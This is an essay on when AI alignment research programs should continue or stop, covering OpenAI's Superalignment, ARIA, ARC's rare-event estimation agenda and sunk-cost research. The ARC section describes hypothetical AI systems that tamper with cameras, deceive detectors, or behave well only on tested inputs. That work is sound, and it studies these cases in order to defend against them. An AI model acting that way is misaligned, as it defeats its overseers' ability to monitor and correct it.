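The end of Superalignment is almost no evidence about whether its central idea is sound. Twenty-five people working for ten months is about 21 researcher-years, which in the invented example would lower the chance that an approach is sound only from 20% to 18%. The drop should probably be even smaller, because Kahn's source said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Anyone who wants to try building an automated alignment researcher should judge the idea by the published experiments and later work. They have much better evidence about OpenAI as a host, and should hesitate to start a program that depends on one executive's standing in a company.

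OpenAI's leaders may have seen discouraging results and kept them private. Nothing in the public statements suggests this, but a company can end a team without explaining what the team had found. The researchers may instead have had good results that they never had time to write up.

ARIA's cancellation is no evidence that its machine learning plan would have failed, because nobody carried it out. Outsiders can infer from it what the program's director expected from the rest of the field, but they can't tell whether weak applicants also influenced him. That is possible because ARIA had asked for a rare combination of researchers, security, governance and outside money. The applications part should yield more evidence, because ARIA is letting its existing projects finish. One of them, led by the company HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical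 models of how those chains operate.

ARIA had asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf AI tools did at each technical goal, so that it could later tell how much the nonprofit had added. If ARIA published the measurements from the teams it paid to prepare proposals, outsiders could also check its forecast by repeating them at the end of 2027 to see whether general models had closed the gap by themselves.

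## The Alignment Research Center continues a slow theory program

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organization in Berkeley, started in 2021. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, even among AI safety groups. For about four years ARC had no benchmark for its progress, but it didn't close the program. In 2025 its researchers narrowed the program's goal and began solving problems within months.

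### What ARC wants to be able to do

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple plan for training a model never to do anything catastrophic. Developers build a detector out of other AI systems to label each of the model's outputs catastrophic or harmless. They search for inputs that are likely to set the detector off, then train the model to behave better on them. The search is very slow if catastrophes are rare, because the developers might have to run the model an enormous number of times to see one.

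ARC would rather estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the model's structure. Its example is a detector that goes off only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, so all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Developers could estimate that chance with about three million runs, but would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the detector go off.

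The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If two of them always occurred together, the true chance would be one in 10¹², a million times higher. ARC therefore wants a formal explanation of a network that includes every connection strong enough to make an estimate badly wrong. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, since only an algorithm has to use it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, wanted people to understand models.

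### From hidden knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC started with a different problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. If the system tampered with the cameras, it would in some sense know that the footage was false, and the researchers wanted a way to get that knowledge out of it. ARC looked for a solution that would work in the worst case but didn't claim to have one. In *ARC's first technical report*, it described its main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard.

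In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu turned to heuristic arguments in "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence". A heuristic argument treats things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. If each input is 1 half the time, both inputs in a pair are 1 a quarter of the time, and treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for how often the output is 1. Pointing out that both pairs include *x*₂ corrects the estimate to 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

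Explanations of this kind might also help with the cameras. If researchers could explain why the footage normally looks fine, they could flag cases where it looks fine for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

Over the next few years, the Alignment Research Center described its work as trying to combine interpretability with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. It paused hiring in January 2024. Its researchers also tried to estimate the chance of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that examined the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs. The team went back to theory on simpler networks.

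After leaving ARC, David Matolcsi wrote a series of posts about obstacles to its plan. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, who seems to work at ARC, later replied that Matolcsi had taken a risk because ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025". The commenter added that the plan had since become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need one of its earlier parts.

### The goal of beating sampling

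ARC's 2025 update reports that conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest since its writer first interned there in 2022. It attributes this to the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at estimating what a network will do.

Averaging a network's outputs on *N* random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC conjectures, in its "matching sampling principle", that a method working from the network's structure can do at least as well in about the time those *N* runs would take. The method may use an explanation about as long as the network's description. Because such an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, ARC now requires one explanation to give accurate estimates, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the same network.

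ARC also forbids the method to assume that a network's behavior on untested inputs resembles its behavior on tested ones, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tries. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, a statistician would guess that it nearly always outputs 1. Under ARC's rule, a method that expected an average of 0 and has no explanation for the pattern may update its estimate only for those 100 inputs and must still guess an average of 0 for the rest.

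The main result so far is about networks with random weights, as networks have before training. A single unit illustrates the principle. Suppose it adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 25. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. An alarm then needs a total more than five standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million runs. This probability can be calculated from the weights and the threshold without running the unit.

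Deeper networks are harder because each unit also applies a rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and the numbers in later layers no longer follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by passing statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computing but gives a better estimate in wide networks.

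They proved that, for networks of any fixed depth, their best method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the estimate has to be accurate enough. The proof covers a simplified type of unit, so they also ran experiments with standard ones. In networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

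The advantage was larger for rare outputs. With the computing needed for about 5,700 ordinary runs, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that many runs does worse than always guessing zero.

None of this is ready for use. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimized it. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and found this slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

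### A contest that sampling was winning

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes to anyone who could improve on ARC's estimates for random networks. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant listed methods of ARC's type as "closed as a competitor".

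For the second phase, the organizers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which they said was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, the same as in the four-layer experiments where the method had already won. A funder would therefore learn less from a good result in the second phase than from one in the first, although the organizers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

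ARC had a fair reason for the change, since it ran the contest to find better ways of using a network's weights. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. But a funder should still count the first phase as a loss on a test that ARC helped design.

### Whether the slow years were misleading

Anyone who judged the program in 2024 by its lack of results would probably have thought the problem less tractable than it was. The basic method was already in an appendix to the 2022 paper. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that its researchers found the details that made the method accurate only because they had reoriented around beating sampling. When Wu and colleagues removed two of their adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

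For about three years, ARC had a workable idea but no target that would have shown its researchers what to fix. One reader of *ARC progress update* welcomed the recent progress "after the proverbial 40 years of desert wandering".

But the new results come from the easiest case. ARC's researchers compare their plan to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case, and they expect the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much more difficult. Their method tracks small departures from a bell curve, while training can make more complicated departures important. Like the easy lemmas in the invented example, the case of random networks might have been solvable even if the whole plan is unsound. MIRI also proved its best theorem in 2016, and nothing comparable followed.

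The results are better evidence about the team, because they show that ARC's researchers can solve a hard problem once it is well defined, which nobody could have known from the earlier work.

### Whether the narrower goal gives up the old one

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists what the full plan needs. Its author, ARC researcher Mike Winer, stresses that he speaks only for himself.

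| Part of the plan | Where it stood, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behavior from its structure | Works for some random networks, and each new type teaches ARC something |
| Spotting structure as training adds it, and using it to improve the estimates | "Half-baked", with no non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot | Now a set of definite technical questions that ARC hasn't got around to |
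| Deciding what behavior to train toward | The most neglected part |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly on the back burner |

The tampered-camera problem belongs in the last row. Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. Better estimates of rare events would fix the first weakness in the simple training plan, that catastrophes may be too rare to find. But they wouldn't help with a model clever enough to fool the detector, which is closer to the problem ARC set out to solve in 2021.

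ARC has therefore set aside its original problem for now but kept the purpose behind it. This was probably a good decision, because the researchers could not tell whether they were getting closer to solving the camera problem, and estimates of rare events would be valuable even if nobody ever solved it.

By redirecting the program, ARC also kept people who knew the older work, including Christiano, who co-wrote both the 2022 and 2026 papers. If ARC had closed in 2024, the idea in the appendix would have survived, because other groups had published versions that track averages and covariances. But those groups had other aims and might have taken much longer to extend it this far.

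An organization that closes a research program usually has to explain why, as MIRI did, if only briefly. ARC redirected its program instead, so it never had to announce a verdict on its 2021 problem. Someone who wants to take up that problem now can't easily tell which approaches ARC thinks won't work and which it simply stopped pursuing.

### What would count as failure

Winer comes closest to giving a stopping rule. He says that good toy examples of finding structure would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag", but he gives no date.

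In 2025 ARC suggested that a compressed version of a network might serve as its explanation, because any structure in the weights should make them easier to compress. By 2026 ARC's researchers no longer thought this worked quite as stated. A network might first put its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the important structure might then be in the function's output instead of the weights. Winer still considers some kind of compression the best guess.

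The matching sampling principle itself would be hard to refute. ARC believes that whenever an estimate based on a network's structure goes wrong, some better argument would explain the error, so it can blame any failure on a missing explanation. ARC also hasn't formally defined "mechanistic", its word for the methods it allows. Wu and colleagues call the broadest version of the conjecture bold. That version would imply that people could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

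Funders should ask ARC for a milestone, because a refutation may never come. ARC has already named a suitable one, a complete method that matches sampling on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights. It reported substantial progress on these networks in 2025, and a complete method would be the first success with trained weights. If ARC couldn't produce one within a year or two, that would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the plan. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped pay for the 2026 paper, is in a position to ask for this milestone.

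A reader of the 2025 update objected that the benefit comes from understanding structure, whether or not a method also uses sampling. ARC's own example with three conditions supports this, since it still takes three million random runs, and so does the first phase of the contest. ARC's best reply is that a deceptive model could exploit any method that relies on samples. However, this matters only if such models exist, and ARC's methods would have to work on trained networks before they could detect one.

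AI companies would also have to cooperate, because ARC plans to build its explanation of a network while the network is being trained. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, reading them after training would be hopeless. ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computing as the training itself, calling this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", but a company racing its competitors may not agree to double its computing.

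ARC doesn't seem to have published a probability that the program will succeed. Christiano, who had stepped away from running ARC, announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director and would spend most of the next six months on its research. He called the agenda "an ambitious bet" and said he was excited about its chances and expected ARC to grow rapidly. Winer, though, thinks it will be years before ARC can test ways of choosing what to train a model toward. If the shortest forecasts of late 2026 are right, that part of the plan will come too late.

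## Sunk costs and the rules proposed against them

During ARC's slow years, outsiders could not have distinguished it from a group that kept going only because of the time it had already put in. Psychologists have tried to measure how much past investment influences such decisions, and several writers have proposed rules for resisting that influence.

### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that was building a plane that radar couldn't detect. The airline had finished 90% of a $10 million project when a competitor began selling a faster and more economical version. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students were told about the same competitor, but their imagined airline had spent nothing yet, and only 10 chose to put $1 million into starting such a plane.

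Past spending also seemed to make people more optimistic. Other students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average if the company had already spent the money, and at 34% if it hadn't. If the leaders of the invented program overestimated the chance that their approach was sound by the same proportion, about a fifth, they would stop after about 244 researcher-years instead of 206. That is almost eight extra years for a team of five.

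The two groups of students didn't face quite the same choice, though. The first could get a $10 million plane for one more million, while the second would get only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second question with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes, but finishing the plane now cost $10 million instead of $1 million. Some of the students who continued may have done so because the plane was nearly finished, which is a sensible reason.

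An experiment with real money avoided this problem. Arkes and Blumer gave random discounts to people buying season tickets at a university theater. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for those who had received $2 and $7 off. With only 54 buyers, this difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared over the last five plays.

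Learning about sunk costs didn't seem to prevent the mistake. Arkes and Blumer described a person who had accidentally bought tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. About a third of the students in an economics class chose the expensive trip, although their textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. Psychology students chose it about as often, whether or not they had taken economics.

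Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later tried to replicate three studies of this aversion to waste and succeeded with two. Arkes and Blumer also point out that stopping makes a loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope of recovering it. That makes long shots especially tempting. They note that long shots at racetracks are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors have already lost money.

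### Responsibility for the first decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive whose company gave $10 million in research money to one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice put 65% of the new money into the division they had chosen if it had done badly, but 46% if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who hadn't made the first choice. Staw called this escalating commitment, and it suggests that someone other than the person who started a program should decide whether it continues.

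Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek object in *Escalation Bias* (1993) that Staw's students couldn't tell which division was the better investment. A student might reasonably think that a struggling division needed the money more. The experiment showed that the students' decisions depended on their past choices, but not that the decisions were bad.

Armstrong and his colleagues also tried to repeat the result with advertising and product design, in seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, students put 54% of the new money into their original choice after bad news and 55% after good news. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported another failed replication in Economics and Business Review (2021). Their participants, also 365 people, gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers had left out a step in which Staw's students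 explained their first choice in writing, and that step may have made his students more committed.

The remaining evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a web page that tracks attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists this failure and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they were responsible for the investment. Research program leaders are usually responsible for the investment, so the effect may be stronger for them than for students imagining a company.

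The broader sunk cost effect has held up somewhat better. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket. People tend to overvalue what they own, but this explained only about a third of the effect. Most people switched, so a donor shouldn't assume that a leader who wants to continue is making this mistake.

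Experience may also help. Oil geologists who considered imaginary drilling ventures were less willing to pay for another well if the venture had already drilled many dry ones. They seem to have treated the dry wells as evidence about the site.

### People who couldn't decide

Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied real decisions using a website that tossed a virtual coin for people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or going on a diet. He surveyed them two and six months later. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2016) analyzes 22,511 tosses. On important decisions, people whose coin favored a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to have made one after two months. After six months, those who had changed because of the coin reported being much happier, by roughly one standard deviation. Changes on less important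 decisions had no measurable effect on happiness.

Most of Levitt's volunteers came through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books, and they were willing to let a coin influence their lives. He received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, and people who had obeyed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer. He thinks these problems inflate the estimate of how often people follow the coin, but sees less reason to doubt the results on happiness.

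If undecided people wait too long, leaders who are torn about a program should lean toward ending it. But Levitt measured the happiness of the person deciding, and a mathematician who leaves a stalled program might be happier while everyone else loses a theorem the mathematician would have proved. His study also can't show that sunk costs caused the delay, because people may have stayed out of fear of change.

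For *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, Perignat and Fleming (2022) interviewed chemists in universities and industry. They argue that the optimism that carries chemists through setbacks also makes it hard for them to abandon projects that are unlikely to succeed. They recommend controls that base the decision to stop on data rather than emotion. Interviews are a good way to learn how chemists think about quitting, but they can't measure how often chemists continue too long.

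### When past spending should count

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reasons to take past spending into account. One reason is that past spending can provide information about a program's chance of success. After years of work, a program may be closer to success, as in the earlier example where every failure ruled something out, but those years may also be evidence that the approach is unsound. This reason can therefore favor either continuing or stopping.

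Another reason is reputation. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in experiments with 3,888 people that others trust decision makers more if they stick to a course of action, and that such decision makers are in fact more trustworthy. A funder known for patience may find it easier to recruit researchers for its next long shot. OpenAI ended a four-year plan after ten months, which gives researchers a reason to doubt the next such promise. But a leader can also gain trust by continuing a bad program while its donors pay for it.

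The third reason is a limited budget. Suppose a funder has $6 million and begins a program that needs all of it. After spending $4 million, the funder discovers a somewhat better program that needs $5 million. It would have chosen the second program at the start, but with $2 million left it can finish only the first. Similarly, researchers with six years until a deadline may be right to finish a mediocre approach if a better one would take eight.

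In all three cases, past spending has changed something that affects the future, such as what people know, whom they trust or what they can afford. A leader can check an argument for continuing by asking whether it would still hold if the team had received its present knowledge and skills as a gift. "We are two lemmas from the end" would still be a good argument, but "we can't let three years go to waste" would not.

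### The pressure to quit early

Researchers also have reasons to quit too soon. Work on existing models is easier to publish than a theory that may take ten years, and its progress is easier to show to a funder. Nobody seems to have measured either pressure in alignment research, so the evidence is what researchers say and what organizations have done.

The testimony about early quitting is fairly direct. AFFINE's organizers blame funding and status for steering newcomers away from long projects. The small number of agent foundations researchers is consistent with this, but also with most researchers thinking agent foundations is a bad bet. Pressure from funding and status probably keeps more people from starting long shots than it causes to quit them.

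The field's work on sparse autoencoders is the best evidence that researchers persisted too long, but Google DeepMind's researchers blamed misleading scores, not a reluctance to waste past work. MIRI stopped both of its programs while it still had money, whereas an organization swayed by sunk costs would probably have continued them. Its December 2019 plan to keep hiring after a disappointing year looks more like escalation of commitment, but its leaders' belief that they were making steady progress would explain the plan equally well.

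A funder therefore needs rules for when to continue a program as well as when to stop it. A leader's previous mistake may also affect the next decision. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in experiments that innovation managers handled a later project differently depending on whether they had persisted too long or quit too early before.

### Four proposed rules

The simplest rule is a fixed deadline, such as three years, which requires no judgment from anyone with a stake in the decision. The model that INSEAD Knowledge describes gives this rule some support, because a funder could set the deadline without a good estimate of the odds of success. But a fixed deadline doesn't account for what people learn during the program.

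Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, proposes "kill criteria" in her book *Quit* (2022). Each combines a state and a date. For example, a team might agree to stop unless it has proved a certain lemma by the end of next year. Duke recommends writing these down before starting, because people judge their chances poorly once they are losing. Planning ahead has some experimental support. In three experiments, people who had planned to deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course of action.

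Duke repeats advice from Astro Teller, who runs X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects. Teller says that someone who wants a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal should train the monkey first, because anyone can build a pedestal. Likewise, the state an alignment program chooses for its stopping rule should depend on the program's hardest step.

Even a well-chosen state will sometimes end a good program. In the earlier example, a funder who stops whenever the lemma is missing will close 30% of the sound programs and 80% of the unsound ones. That can be worthwhile, but the funder should know beforehand what share of sound programs the rule is likely to close.

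A third rule gives the decision to outsiders. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested this at a real organization and found conditional support for separating the person who starts a project from the person who decides whether to continue it. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making decision makers more responsive to evidence. One of the most effective was to make bad outcomes less threatening to the decision maker, which an exit grant would do for researchers.

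The fourth rule is to ask whether a newcomer would start the program today. The best-known case is in Andy Grove's book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. In 1985 Intel was losing money on memory chips, the product it had built its business on. Grove, then Intel's president, asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that the new boss would get out of memory chips, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves.

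This question can be too harsh on a program, because a newcomer would have to learn what the team already knows. Suppose the approach in the invented example has a 10% chance of being sound. Another 48 researcher-years would then give the existing team a 2.2% chance of success, compared with 1.9% for the best other use of that time. A newcomer who needed 20 researcher-years to catch up would have to spend 68 for the same 2.2% chance, and the best other use of 68 researcher-years would have a 2.7% chance. The newcomer would refuse to start a program that the existing team should continue. It is better to ask whether a newcomer who inherited the team and its notes would keep going.

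### Lakatos and Feyerabend

Philosophers of science had a similar argument fifty years ago. In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos argued that when one prediction of a research program fails, scientists keep the program and protect its central assumptions, which he called the hard core, by changing less important ones. He called a program progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

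When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some of them predicted another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a different theory, general relativity.

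Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, replied that this standard forbids nothing unless it includes a time limit. A degenerating program may recover, and he argued that if scientists may wait a while for that, they may also wait a little longer. Lakatos knew of such recoveries. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute this. A century later, chemists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37.

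Lakatos answered that he wasn't telling scientists when to quit. They could rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted its poor record. But he thought they would mostly have to work in private, because journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse them money. Feyerabend called this anarchism in disguise. He argued that if the standard lets scientists do as they like, only the institutions' power over money and publication makes them stop.

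In alignment, the deadline provides the time limit that Feyerabend found missing. He asked why researchers shouldn't wait a little longer, and the answer is that they could do something else before time runs out. But the deadline is when a result would become useless, and the program may have stopped making progress long before then.

Lakatos judges researchers and funders separately, so by his standard MIRI could stop paying for agent foundations while its researchers reasonably carried on, which is roughly what happened in 2024. His advice to foundations is riskier in such a small field. Someone could revive Prout's idea a century later, but if every funder refused the few people who work on agent foundations, there might be nobody left to revive that work before the deadline.

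Lakatos's test is easiest to apply to programs that make predictions. Smith and colleagues predicted that sparse autoencoders would beat probes on unfamiliar prompts, and they didn't. ARC can blame any bad estimate on a missing explanation, which looks like a way of protecting its central assumptions. But its researchers also predicted how their method's error would depend on a network's depth and width, which others can test. MIRI's correct prediction about AI systems' preferences is little evidence of whether its mathematical program was progressive, because the prediction didn't come from the theorems.

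### The rules applied to the cases

The table shows what each rule would have advised in the cases described earlier. It applies a three-year deadline to every program and counts only the states and dates that the teams set themselves. Outside reviewers see only what outsiders could see, while the newcomer inherits the team and its knowledge. The entries for reviewers and newcomers are partly guesses.

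| Decision | Three-year deadline | State by a date | Outside reviewers | Newcomer | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's undisclosed program, 2017 | Continue | No answer, because MIRI set a review date but no state | No answer, because they couldn't see the work | Continue | MIRI |
| The same program, 2020 | Stop in early 2020 | Stop in December 2019, if MIRI had written down the results it expected | No answer | Continue in 2019, stop in December 2020 | MIRI |
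| MIRI's agent foundations team, 2024 | Stop in 2017, or in 2019 if a major result restarts the clock | No answer, because the agenda named no state | Probably divided | Stop at MIRI, continue with other donors | Everyone, for the published papers |
| Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, 2025 | Continue until 2027, counting from the start of 2024 | Stop in March 2025 | Probably stop in early 2025 | Stop in March 2025 | Everyone, from March 2025 |
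| OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Continue until July 2026 | No answer, because OpenAI set no intermediate goals | Continue | Continue, but at another organization | Everyone for the published research, OpenAI for the computing power |
| ARC, 2024 | Stop | No answer until ARC set a clear goal in 2025, then continue | Probably narrow the goal | Narrow the goal | Mostly ARC |

A three-year deadline would have ended MIRI's undisclosed program about ten months sooner, just as Open Philanthropy was awarding MIRI its largest grant. It would also have closed ARC shortly before its best results, and let Google's team continue with autoencoders for almost two years after the team's own experiment gave disappointing results. A five-year deadline would have spared ARC but let MIRI's program continue until 2022. No single deadline suits all three, because the theorists needed longer to test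 their ideas than Google's researchers, who could test theirs in months.

Kill criteria can't be applied to most of the rows, because nobody had specified in advance a state that would end the program. Google's team did choose a test that autoencoders should pass if they were going to be useful, and under the rule the team should have stopped as soon as the results came in. If Soares had similarly written down in 2017 the results he still lacked in December 2019, MIRI would have had to end the program a year sooner, or at least explain why it was continuing.

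Outside reviewers would have been most useful at MIRI between 2018 and 2020, but only with the kind of confidential access given in 2016. For agent foundations in 2024, reviewers could have read nearly everything and still disagreed about what counts as success. The same is true of the Google team's larger decision in December 2025 to give up complete reverse-engineering, a goal Gao still defends.

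When leaders ask what a newcomer would do, the answer mostly reflects what they already believe, because they have to imagine the newcomer. In December 2019, MIRI's leaders would probably have imagined someone who shared their optimism. Grove's question worked because he and Moore already knew the answer and found it hard to act on. A real newcomer is a better test. Malo Bourgon was fairly new as MIRI's chief executive when the agent foundations team closed, but he came from inside the institute, and the decisive doubts came from the team's founders.

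Applying the deadline in 2024 would have meant stopping ARC's program. Reviewers and newcomers would probably have advised ARC that year to narrow its goal, which it did the following year. A rule that allows only stopping or continuing would have excluded the option that worked, so kill criteria should specify whether failure means closing the program or changing its target.

None of the rules would have warned the Superalignment researchers, because the rules are for evaluating research and the researchers' problem was with their employer. They could have written kill criteria for OpenAI instead, for example by agreeing to raise the problem publicly or move the work elsewhere if they didn't have a stated share of the computing power by the end of 2023.
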